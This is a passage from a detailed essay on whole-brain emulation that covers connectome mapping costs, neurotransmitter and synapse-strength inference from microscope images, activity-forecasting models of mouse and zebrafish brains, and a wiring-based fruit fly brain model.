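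The earlier map of the female fly brain cost more than $40 million, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*. Proofreading made up about 95% of that, or at least $270 per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A complete mouse connectome for $100 million would cost about $1.40 per neuron.

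The mouse would also be harder to trace than its neuron count suggests. It has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly, but Wellcome estimated that it has more than 10,000 times as much neural wiring as a fly. Proofreaders have to check the wiring, so a mouse neuron would probably need more work with the same tools than the fly's cost per neuron suggests.

### From $14 billion to $100 million

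According to Wellcome's 2023 report, imaging the mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. At the midpoints of these ranges, proofreading makes up 98% of the combined cost.

If AI cut the cost of proofreading a hundredfold, to $140 million, the total would fall about 37-fold, to $390 million. Imaging would account for the other $250 million, so better tracing software could save at most another $140 million.

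This sum also leaves out the cost of computing. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's figures and lists about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. With that item included, a hundredfold cut in proofreading would reduce the total only about 13-fold. The table also shows the effect of the 28-fold cut that PATHFINDER seems to offer compared with Wellcome's estimate.

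| | Wellcome's midpoints | Proofreading cut 28-fold | Proofreading cut 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Proofreading | $14 billion | $500 million | $140 million |
| Imaging and proofreading | $14.25 billion | $750 million | $390 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| All three | $15.05 billion | $1.55 billion | $1.19 billion |

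None of these totals is close to $100 million. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein barcodes and PATHFINDER together make that price possible within about five years. E11 Bio had already set almost the same goal in December 2024, when Payne, its founder, predicted a hundredfold cut in the cost of a mouse connectome in five years. Balwit gives the target as $100 million. The number therefore looks more like an ambitious engineering goal than an independent cost estimate.

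Expansion microscopy would have to make the imaging cheaper. Payne expects expanded tissue and light-sheet microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, which would bring Wellcome's $250 million down to $25 million. The best evidence that light microscopes can do this imaging comes from LICONN, a method that Google developed with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. LICONN expands the tissue and stains its proteins to show the outlines of the neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2025), in *A new light on neural connections*, describe it as the first use of light microscopy to map all the neurons and connections in a block of brain tissue, and report that it worked as well as electron microscopy.

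That removes a serious doubt about whether light images are good enough for tracing, but a whole brain is much harder to handle than a block. At the twentyfold expansion Schons has in mind, a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would swell to about four litres of gel, which technicians would have to cut up without losing tissue.

Protein barcodes would reduce the proofreading by making neighbouring neurons look different. In E11 Bio's PRISM, each neuron produces a random subset of 18 protein tags, which allows 262,143 combinations. Payne and colleagues expanded a piece of mouse hippocampus fivefold, imaged it over seven rounds of staining, and found that 80% of the cell bodies in the sample had a unique barcode. The barcodes first help segmentation software detect where one neuron ends and another begins. An automatic proofreading step then joins nearby fragments with matching barcodes,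 even across a gap where tissue is missing.

With both steps, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error. This is impressive for a pilot study, and the ability to cross gaps could be just as valuable. Payne and colleagues point out that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, because lost or damaged slices break the data into separate pieces. But the eightfold gain applies only to neurons that made enough of the tags, and the comparison was with a single-colour image of the same tissue, so it doesn't show how much barcodes would add to a system as good as PATHFINDER. Barcodes also become less distinctive over longer distances, because a whole mouse brain has far more neurons than there are combinations of 18 tags, though E11 Bio plans to add more tags.

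PATHFINDER has the strongest test results of the three, but its published test used electron microscope images. LICONN's images come from light microscopes. PRISM expands tissue fivefold, so its images are coarser than those the twentyfold expansion in Schons's plan would produce. Nobody has yet shown all three advances working together on the same tissue.

If the gains from PATHFINDER and barcodes combined perfectly, a mouse connectome would cost between $96 million and $168 million. Wellcome's midpoints imply that a person-year of proofreading costs about $140,000. PATHFINDER would reduce the work to 3,600 person-years, and barcodes would reduce it a further eightfold to 450, which would cost $63 million. Imaging would add $25 million. Segmentation would add between $8 million and $80 million, because Payne expects more efficient software to make it 10 to 100 times cheaper.

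So $100 million is possible in theory, but only if nearly everything goes right. The gains from barcodes and PATHFINDER would have to multiply, even though both tools fix many of the same errors. That would leave less than a minute of human work per neuron. The $100 million also excludes the cost of developing the methods and storing the data. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes and discard most of the original data.

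The five-year schedule is just as demanding. PRISM's pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger. E11 Bio aims to increase the volume it maps about tenfold each year. At that rate, counting from the pilot's publication in October 2025, it would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030. Software can scale that quickly, but E11 Bio would also need to get its viruses into nearly every neuron in the brain, stain litres of gel evenly and buy enough microscopes.

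### Whole mouse brains and human brains

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest dense reconstruction is still the cubic millimetre of visual cortex from MICrONS, an American collaboration. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* counts about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses in it. The MICrONS Consortium proofread only a subset of those neurons, and Li and colleagues note that proofreading has continued for years after the imaging.

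Google's current mouse project covers only a small part of the brain. Google Research compares it to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small portion of the genome while they improved the technology. Jain and Lichtman write in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that many laboratories are still trying to devise a way to map a whole mouse brain, and that doing so will take far more automation and computing. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger still considered whole mammalian brains "far out of reach", although they work on the tool that makes Schons optimistic.

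A human brain would be even harder to map. Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years works out to about three hours of proofreading per mouse neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 250 billion hours, or roughly 125 million person-years. If people could proofread human tissue at the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, the total would fall to about nine million person-years. That is still more than 2,000 times the remaining work for a mouse, so a human map would require almost fully automatic proofreading. The map would also produce up to a zettabyte of data, or a billion terabytes, which Google Research considers beyond existing technology.

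## Reading neurotransmitters and synapse strength from brain images

Even a perfectly traced brain map doesn't give each synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron), its strength, or how long its effect lasts. At a synapse, an electron microscope shows the membranes of the two cells, the cleft between them, the vesicles (tiny bubbles) that hold the neurotransmitter, and the postsynaptic density, a dark patch on the receiving side where the receptors sit. Machine learning can recover the missing properties only if they correlate with the shapes of these structures.

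In mammals, the sign of a synapse (excitatory or inhibitory) is fairly easy to recover. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses in the Juvenile Rat* explains that synapses in the cerebral cortex with a thick postsynaptic density are generally excitatory and those with a thin one inhibitory. Experts can see the difference, and software can already sort synapses this way in large datasets.

Insect synapses are harder because people can't reliably tell the transmitters apart by eye. Biologists have to use genetic or antibody tests, which can take weeks for each type of neuron. When a machine-learning team started on the problem, biologists had identified the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain. At two weeks per type, the rest would have taken one laboratory about 240 years.

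### Training a network on fly synapses

*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to distinguish six transmitters. Of these, acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA act quickly, while dopamine, serotonin and octopamine mostly act as slower neuromodulators.

To label the training synapses, the team collected 356 cell types whose transmitters earlier studies had established, and used the neurons' overall shapes to find the same types in electron microscope maps. This works because a fly's neurons look much the same from one individual to the next. The team then assigned each neuron's known transmitter to all its synapses instead of labelling them one by one. This relies on Dale's law, a rule of thumb that each neuron releases the same main transmitter at all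 its synapses.

This produced about 212,000 labelled synapses from the female brain that FlyWire mapped, and another 840,000 from HemiBrain, a map of part of another fly's brain. For each synapse, the network received a cube of the surrounding image 640 nanometres wide. On neurons it hadn't trained on, it labelled 87% of synapses correctly in the whole-brain images and 78% in HemiBrain. When the team pooled the predictions for each neuron's synapses, 94% of neurons in the whole-brain images and 91% in HemiBrain had the right label. Accuracy also stayed high when the team trained and tested the network on different brain regions, so it probably wasn't just recognising where a synapse was.

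To find out which cues the network used, Eckstein and colleagues trained a second network to redraw a synapse as though it used a different transmitter, then looked at what changed. Acetylcholine synapses had slightly brighter clefts than GABA or glutamate synapses, and glutamate vesicles were slightly larger than GABA vesicles. Measurements on 222 real images confirmed these differences. But a simple classifier using three such features told the three fast transmitters apart with only 52% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The network must also use cues that nobody has identified, so it is hard to predict where it will fail.

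### What pooling can and can't correct

To pool the predictions, the software gives a neuron the most common label among its synapses, or marks it uncertain if the top two labels are less than 10 percentage points apart. It also calculates a confidence score from the network's error rates on test data. Suppose the network labels 90 of a neuron's 100 synapses acetylcholine and 10 GABA. On test neurons that used acetylcholine, it labelled 95% of synapses correctly and 2% as GABA. The neuron's score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.86.

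The labeling errors must be concentrated in particular neurons. Pooling the synapse labels still gave the wrong label for about 6% of the neurons tested, all of which had more than 30 synapses. If each synapse had an independent 87% chance of getting the right label, most of the labels would be wrong for only about three in ten million neurons with 31 synapses.

The table compares independent errors with a made-up case that fits the published results better. In the made-up case, the network mislabels 90% of the synapses on 6% of the neurons and about 8% of the synapses on the rest, so its accuracy per synapse is still 87%.

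| Synapses pooled | Neurons correct if errors are independent | Neurons correct if errors are concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| 31 | more than 99.999% | 94.0% |

Pooling predictions across a neuron's synapses removes scattered errors, but it does not correct neurons that the network consistently misclassifies, however many synapses they have. The comparison is only rough because the published accuracies are averages over six transmitters, some much harder to recognise than others.

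The worst real example is the Kenyon cells, which help flies remember smells. They release acetylcholine, but the network labelled 99.9% of them as dopamine neurons in both brains. Eckstein and colleagues had left these cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual and they probably release other signalling chemicals too. The cells' own synapses may resemble dopamine synapses in the features the network uses. Parts of neighbouring dopamine synapses in the image cubes seem a less likely cause, because the network made the same mistake on the cells' dendrites, their input branches, where dopamine synapses are sparse.

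A neuron's developmental family can help check the network's label, because about 88% of families in the fly brain seem to use a single transmitter. For example, in a set of six matching neurons, one for each leg, the network labelled three as glutamate neurons. Most of their family had the label acetylcholine, so all six probably use acetylcholine. This check can catch isolated mistakes, but it fails for Kenyon cells because the network mislabelled their whole families.

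Comparing the two sides of the brain has the same weakness. The labels differed in only 2.5% of 1,586 pairs of matching left and right neurons, but a network that mislabels a cell type will usually mislabel it on both sides.

Predictions can also be unreliable for rare transmitters. The serotonin examples in the whole-brain training set came from only five neurons, and the network correctly labelled just 33% of the known serotonin cell types in that brain. It correctly labelled 90% of known dopamine types, but that doesn't mean a dopamine label is 90% likely to be correct. The network labelled 6,052 neurons as dopamine neurons, not counting Kenyon cells and sensory neurons, whereas earlier studies had estimated that the brain has only about 130. If that estimate is right, at least 97% of these labels are wrong. Some of the extra neurons may really release dopamine, and Eckstein and colleagues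 suspect that many release a second chemical that causes the network to mislabel them.

The network also has to choose one of its six options even when none is right. It labelled 114 light-sensing neurons as octopamine neurons, although they probably use histamine. It also can't assign two transmitters to one neuron, which may matter quite often. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined 7,102 neurons from fly larvae and found that 612 had active marker genes for both GABA and glutamate, while 361 had them for both GABA and acetylcholine. Active genes don't prove that a neuron releases both chemicals, but these numbers make Dale's law a less safe assumption. Giving the network a separate yes-or-no output for each transmitter would allow two answers, but the team would need examples of neurons that release two transmitters to train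 it.

Even a correct transmitter label may not reveal whether a synapse excites or inhibits. In the fly brain, acetylcholine excites and GABA inhibits, but glutamate can do either, depending on the receptors. Eckstein and colleagues calculated from gene data that about 80% of central-brain neurons have active genes for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one. In one circuit that helps flies turn away from unpleasant smells, the fly would turn one way if glutamate were purely inhibitory and the other way if it were purely excitatory, so a modeller with the correct wiring and transmitters could still predict the wrong direction. The team suspects that glutamate excites at some points in this circuit and inhibits at others.

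### Synapse size as a measure of strength

Strength should be easier to infer from shape, because a larger synapse has room for more receptors and more places to release transmitter. Synapse sizes vary enough to be informative. *Illuminating Relationships Between the Pre- and Post-synapse* reports that the area of the postsynaptic density varies about 70-fold in the hippocampus.

*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler et al., 2021) is the most direct test of whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. In slices of mouse cortex, the researchers made one neuron fire and measured the voltage change in a connected neuron. They then used a light microscope to find every place where the two cells seemed to touch, and an electron microscope to check which of these contacts were synapses and how large they were. Strength increased linearly with size.

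*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind this work, describes a very small sample of ten pairs, with average responses between 0.15 and 2.3 millivolts. The correlation between the response and the total area of the pair's synapses was 0.73, and it held after Schuhknecht corrected for the weakening of signals as they travel along the receiving neuron's branches.

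A correlation of 0.73 means that size accounts for about 53% of the variance in strength. Estimating a connection's strength from its size would reduce the typical error by only about a third, compared with giving every connection the average strength. With just ten pairs, the true correlation is also very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.93, so size might explain as little as 3% of the variance or as much as 87%.

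Some of the unexplained variance must be measurement error, but much of it could come from release probability, the chance that a spike makes the synapse release a vesicle. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings in rat cortex in which responses varied 20-fold but were only weakly related to the number of synapses. Simulations suggested that differences in release probability were the main reason. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for synapses in the hippocampus. Larger synapses tend to have higher release probabilities, so size probably captures part of this effect.

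It is also unclear how many vesicles a synapse can release at once. Many neuroscientists had assumed that each synapse has a single release site, but Holler and colleagues estimated an average of at least 2.7. *Nano-organization of synapses defines synaptic release properties at cortical neuron dendritic spines* supports the idea that larger synapses coordinate the release of several vesicles. It also identifies protein clusters that seem to mark separate release sites, but fewer than 35% of the synapses have more than one cluster. If the rest have one site each, those synapses would need an average of nearly six sites to bring the overall average to 2.7. The two studies used different methods, so their results may not conflict, but modellers can't yet confidently infer the number of release sites from a synapse's size.

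The rule that a synapse's strength is proportional to its size also fails in at least one other part of the brain. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* examined a giant synapse in the hearing pathway of young rodents and found that strength rose with roughly the cube root of the contact area. Doubling the area would make such a synapse only about 27% stronger. The study estimated area from clusters of a transmitter-carrying protein, not from the postsynaptic density, but the departure from proportionality is too large to ignore. A team emulating a whole brain would have to measure how strength depends on size separately for many kinds of synapse.

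It would also have to decide which conditions to calibrate for. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* points out that temperature and the amount of calcium in the surrounding fluid both change release probability. A synapse can therefore be stronger or weaker in a laboratory slice than in a living brain, even if its shape is the same.

Imperfect estimates might be good enough for some purposes. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, and random errors in their strengths would partly cancel out, though errors in the same direction would not, as with the transmitter labels. And if a memory depends on particular synapses being unusually strong for their size, estimates that are right on average would not preserve it.

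### Receptors, channels and other missing parts

How long a signal lasts depends partly on the receptors. AMPA and NMDA receptors both respond to glutamate, but AMPA receptors usually close within milliseconds, while NMDA receptors respond for much longer and help trigger learning. There is good evidence that synapse size predicts the number of both. *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors* describes an experiment in rat cortex that used gold particles to mark the receptors in electron microscope images. The area of the postsynaptic density explained 73% to 86% of the variance in the number of particles.

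This is encouraging for davidad's hope that a scan could skip most of the receptor labelling, but the result covers only two receptor families in two layers of one brain area. Each family includes subtypes with different speeds, which a count of the whole family doesn't distinguish. Size also predicts both families at once, so it is a poor guide to a synapse with an unusual balance of the two.

Shape was less useful for predicting the timing of responses in the cerebellum. *Selective targeting of unipolar brush cell subtypes by cerebellar mossy fibers* compared electrical responses with the shapes of unusually large, brush-like synapses. The fast response was larger in cells with larger brushes, but the slow response's size and fading time were not related to the brush's area or the area of contact. With only six cells, the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship. It also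 measured only overall shape, so a neural network might find clues in finer details.

Another way to fill in missing properties is to identify a neuron's type from its shape and wiring, then look up which genes that type uses. Jain and Lichtman reported in 2026 that machine-learning systems can classify neurons by shape and connections, and described early successes in predicting cell types and molecular features directly from electron microscope images. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* combined a transmitter classifier with genetic measurements from dozens of cell types in the fly's visual system. These measurements gave the classifier reliable examples to learn from.

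Gene data can show which receptors a neuron makes, but not where on the neuron they are. Eckstein and colleagues therefore doubt that matching neurons to gene data will be enough to predict receptors at individual synapses. A typical value for a cell type also leaves out how experience has changed an individual animal's neurons. Such values could help a team emulate a generic fly or mouse brain, but would help much less in reproducing a particular animal's.

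Some properties may leave no visible trace. If two synapses look identical but contain different receptor subtypes, a network can't learn to tell them apart from the images. The same applies to the ion channels along a neuron's membrane. Neuromodulators are a clearer case because they can change how a circuit behaves without altering its structure. An image of preserved tissue might show which neurons could release dopamine, but not how much was present at a given moment.

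Neurons store neuropeptides, small proteins they use as signals, in large vesicles with dark centres. Software could learn to find these vesicles in brain images, but that wouldn't show which of a fly's approximately 53 neuropeptides and related hormones a neuron releases.

Gap junctions are channels that connect two neurons directly, so electrical signals can pass between them without a neurotransmitter. The membranes at a gap junction are only a few nanometres apart, about the width of one pixel in the whole-brain fly images. Gap junctions may be hard to see only because current scans are too coarse, so finer images could help.

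### Whether shape is enough

Direct labelling avoids much of this guesswork, and methods such as LICONN can show some of the molecules in the same tissue as the wiring. But labelling takes extra rounds of staining, and researchers have to choose which molecules to label before they scan. Inference from shape takes almost no extra work per synapse once a network is trained, and a team can run an improved network on old images.

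In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad suggested a compromise of labelling receptors only in samples and predicting them from shape elsewhere. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that measurements from a few hundred pairs of connected neurons might be enough to train such a predictor for a whole nervous system. That estimate is speculative and comes from work on flies, whose neurons are far more standardised than a mammal's.

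An experiment to settle the question would extend the work of Holler and colleagues. A team would record from several hundred connected pairs of neurons, measuring the strength of each connection, how quickly its effect fades and how often it fails to release transmitter. The team would then preserve and expand the tissue, find the synapses between each pair, and label as many receptors and channels as possible. If 300 pairs showed the same correlation of 0.73, the confidence interval for the share of variance in strength that synapse size explains would be about 45% to 61%, instead of 3% to 87%.

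The team would train one model on shape alone and another on shape plus the molecular labels. Both would then predict the electrical measurements for neurons they hadn't trained on, including neurons from other animals, other brain regions and unusual cell types. Without the unusual cell types, the test could easily miss a failure like the one with Kenyon cells. Repeated recordings from the same pairs would show how accurate any prediction could be, given the noise in the measurements.

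If the two models did equally well and came close to that limit, shape would be enough for the connections tested. If the molecular labels improved the predictions substantially, a whole-brain scan would probably need them too. If both models did badly, that would suggest the labels were also missing something important.

For emulating an individual, the most important comparison would be among synapses of the same type and size, including some from animals that had recently learned a task. A model could score well overall by recognising cell types and measuring synapse size, yet fail to predict which of two similar-looking synapses was stronger. If the molecular labels could predict that difference and shape couldn't, an emulation built from shape alone might behave like a typical member of the species but lack some of the original animal's memories.

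## Models trained on recordings of mouse and zebrafish brains

If images of a dead brain don't show how its synapses behave, researchers can film neurons in a living animal and train a neural network to predict their activity. This approach needs little or no wiring data. The two main examples from 2025 are a model of the mouse visual cortex and a public benchmark for predicting activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish.

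The two projects set different tasks. Let A(t) be the activity of every recorded neuron at time step t. A forecasting model, like those for the zebrafish, takes the last C steps and predicts the next H:

Â(t+1), …, Â(t+H) = f(A(t−C+1), …, A(t), S)

Here Â is the prediction and S is what the researchers know about the stimulus, such as the pattern on a screen. The mouse model predicts Â(t) = g(S, B), where S is the video the mouse has seen so far and B is its behaviour. It doesn't use past activity. Training adjusts f or g until the predictions come close to the recordings.

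### The mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice, made mostly while the mice watched natural videos. Its model has four parts. The first estimates the mouse's view of the screen from eye tracking. The second converts running speed and pupil size into a measure of how alert the mouse is. The third, called the core, is the largest and combines both outputs into a description of the moving scene. The fourth predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one point in the scene.

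The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons, and then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse to score above 0.65 on new videos, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model explains about 42% of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses.

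The model also worked on kinds of images it hadn't trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, it scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to lines at a particular angle. For the 43% of neurons with a reasonably clear preference, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 7 degrees of the measured one. Researchers can therefore run some experiments on the model instead of the mouse, even after cutting up the mouse's brain for imaging.

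A model trained on recordings of the mouse whose visual cortex MICrONS mapped describes each neuron by 512 weights. From these weights, a simple classifier picked the right visual area out of four 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It picked the right cell type out of 11 only 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from depth, because different cell types sit at different depths and image quality falls with depth, but the weights still helped when the classifier already knew the depth. Companion studies used the weights to predict which neurons connect, and their predictions were better than physical closeness alone would allow. Recordings therefore contain some information about anatomy, but the classifier gets cell types wrong too often to replace a scan.

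### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, and they are the only vertebrates in which researchers can record the activity of single cells across the whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict this activity. It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old larva, made over about two hours under nine visual conditions, such as moving stripes, flashes and darkness. The recording has 7,879 time steps of 0.9 seconds each. Models must predict the next 32 steps (about 29 seconds) from either the last four steps or the last 256 (almost four minutes).

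The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between a neuron's predicted and actual brightness. The team also scored two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

Most models beat both baselines, but recent activity quickly becomes less useful as predictions reach further ahead. For predictions up to ten steps ahead, or about nine seconds, the best simple average covered only the last four steps. For later steps, an average over about two minutes worked better. At 32 steps ahead, models given only the last four steps beat the stimulus baseline in 53 of 120 runs, and models given the longer history did better.

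Given the longer history, a model that predicts each neuron only from its own past did about as well as models that could combine information from many neurons. A model can therefore score well on this test without representing any circuit, even though neurons clearly influence each other. This is a particular problem for anyone hoping to turn these models into emulations.

The best of the original models at predicting one step ahead from a short history worked directly on the three-dimensional film. *Aster* (2026) puts its error at 0.0182, or 1.8% of a neuron's baseline brightness. Quiet neurons are easy to predict, so a small error isn't necessarily impressive. Errors also can't be compared across datasets. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but its model predicts the probability of a spike, not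 brightness.

AI has made designing these models much faster. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a language model that wrote and repeatedly revised forecasting programs. The best program beat all of ZAPBench's original models except when forecasting one step ahead, and a separate program for that task reached an error of 0.0176. Aster, another automated system, took two and a half days to produce a model that matched the human-designed one with 190 times less computing. But the error fell only 3%, from 0.0182 to 0.0176. Nobody knows how much lower it could go, since brain activity is partly random.

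### More data and larger models

Wang and colleagues' mouse model became more accurate as they increased the training data from 4 to 76 minutes, and they credit most of its improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset.

The zebrafish results are less encouraging. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) found that first training their model on about ten times as much data from other larvae made almost no difference. Adding parameters didn't help either. The mouse model may transfer better because it learns a shared description of the visual scene and then fits each neuron separately, while the fish model has to transfer patterns between brains whose neurons are in different places. Zanichelli and colleagues consider learning from limited data the main challenge for this kind of zebrafish model. If recordings from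 other animals don't help, the only remedy is to record the same fish for longer, which is difficult.

### Why accurate prediction isn't emulation

In the mouse model, each recorded neuron is a separate output of the core, so deleting one wouldn't affect the others, whereas silencing a neuron in a real brain affects the cells it connects to. The recordings also cover only excitatory neurons in part of the cortex. The core replaces everything else between the screen and the recorded cells, including the eye and the inhibitory neurons, but its internal units don't correspond to any of these.

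Models also lose no points for failing to predict how a neuron's response varies when a mouse sees the same video again. The scoring method counts this variation as noise that no model could predict, but some of it must come from activity elsewhere in the brain, which an emulation would have to reproduce.

Neither kind of model learns from experience after training, so each is at best like a frozen emulation, and it lacks a frozen emulation's wiring. In one ZAPBench condition, the experimenters changed how far each swimming stroke moved the scene, and the fish adjusted its strokes. A model might forecast the brain activity that accompanies this adjustment, but it has no synapses that could change to produce the adjustment.

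Many different mechanisms can also fit the same recordings. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known exactly. The circuit has 36 neural units that turn the motion each eye sees into swimming commands. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity. The team trained the programs on three combinations of motion and held back a fourth.

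The best program's error on familiar motion was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting models, but its accuracy fell sharply on the held-back motion. The researchers compared its internal connections with the real ones. The program had largely missed the connections from early visual units to later ones, and had made the later units drive each other instead. It relied on its memory of recent activity, while the real circuit relies on what the fish sees.

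Even the correct model can predict poorly when it lacks some of the circuit's input. When the researchers gave the true circuit the past activity but hid the visual input, it did worse than a guess that activity would stay the same. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, whereas in the recording the stripes kept moving. Real experiments always leave out some of what drives the brain. ZAPBench, for instance, records the visual stimulus but not what the fish smells or feels. Prediction error is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has the right mechanism.

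Adding some wiring data fixed most of this. The researchers told the language model which units connect, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program it then wrote performed much better on the held-back motion and recovered the right pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its errors in the connections fell more than 30-fold.

This suggests that a wiring map and recordings of the same neurons might together reveal synapse strength, which is hard to read from images. But the simulation supplied clean data from every unit a thousand times a second, which no real experiment can do. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the ZAPBench fish, which will allow a harder test. The method couldn't be used directly on a donated human brain, because nobody can record most of its neurons before death.

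### Imitating a human brain

Some people see imitating brain activity as a shortcut to human-like AI. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that researchers could do this without copying anyone's brain in full. They could record many people looking at the same images and train one network to match each person's activity in turn, so that it learns what their brains have in common. Recordings can supply information that ordinary labels leave out. For example, a driver's gaze shows which parts of a scene are important. The essay concedes that ordinary training on more data usually works better, but suggests that imitation could produce general AI long before anyone emulates a brain. This would defeat the purpose of building emulations first, because the AI wouldn't be a copy of any trusted person.

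Thiergart shared davidad's fear that such a network would fail in new situations, and argued in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* that the real obstacle would be getting enough good recordings. She thought a model the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 might be large enough, but worried that it could be powerful without being aligned with human values. Davidad thought neural activity would be slightly better training material than text, because it carries more information about the processes that produce behaviour, but he didn't think this removed the danger. They didn't reject brain data entirely, and had a funding proposal open to test whether it could make language models better at predicting text and closer to human preferences.

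Sandberg thought a scan's structural detail would make a system more likely to be truly human-like. He was fairly hopeful that researchers could detect a fake by testing whether it responds for the same causal reasons as a brain. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many features of something is to be that thing.

The simulated fish is a warning against relying on that principle, since faking 36 units was easier for the best unconstrained program than reproducing them. However, that program was trained on only three kinds of motion, and more varied data would rule out more fakes. The mouse model was trained on varied natural video and did generalise to new patterns. But those patterns were dots and stripes, which are simpler than the training videos, while a model of an AI safety researcher would have to work on problems that nobody has solved.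 On present evidence, Thiergart and davidad have the stronger case.

### Depth, speed and coverage

Thiergart's obstacle, the lack of good recordings, is mostly physical. The mouse and zebrafish experiments had very different strengths.

| | Mouse visual cortex | Zebrafish larva |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once | about 8,000–10,000 | 71,721 |
| Share of the brain's neurons | about 0.01% | 70–80% |
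| Images per second | 6–7 | about 1 |
| Length of recording | about an hour | about two hours |
| Depth reached | 0.42 mm | most of the brain |

To overcome scattering, Wang and colleagues had to multiply the laser power by about 2.7 for every 0.22 millimetres of depth. They used up to 100 milliwatts to reach 0.42 millimetres. At that rate, reaching one millimetre would take about 1.4 watts, which could overheat the tissue. The human cortex is two to three millimetres thick, and much of the brain lies beneath it.

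*State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that most films of neurons also run at only 1 to 30 images a second. The ZAPBench microscope took about one image a second, roughly a hundredth of the highest known spike rate in zebrafish. A microscope can capture only a limited number of image points per second, so filming faster means covering less of the brain or accepting a coarser or noisier image. Stronger light reduces the noise but harms the cells, and this harm also kept the session from lasting much longer.

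Software such as CASCADE can estimate spike rates from the neurons' glow in these films. But if a neuron fires several times during one image, no program can reliably recover the exact timing of the spikes. Pooling data from many animals shows what mice have in common, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem because it adds no neurons from any one mouse.

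## Fly brain models built from wiring, and the virtual fly of 2026

The mouse and zebrafish models predict activity with little or no knowledge of the wiring. Fly researchers have a complete wiring map, so they can start from the wiring and fill in the rest with simple assumptions. In 2024 a model built this way correctly predicted the results of most of the fly experiments its makers tried. In March 2026 a start-up gave the same model a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

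### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. For a neuron with voltage v and synaptic input g, the equations are:

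dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is the 20 milliseconds over which the voltage leaks away, and τ is the 5 milliseconds over which an input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by a weight w after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The weight of each connection is:

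w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

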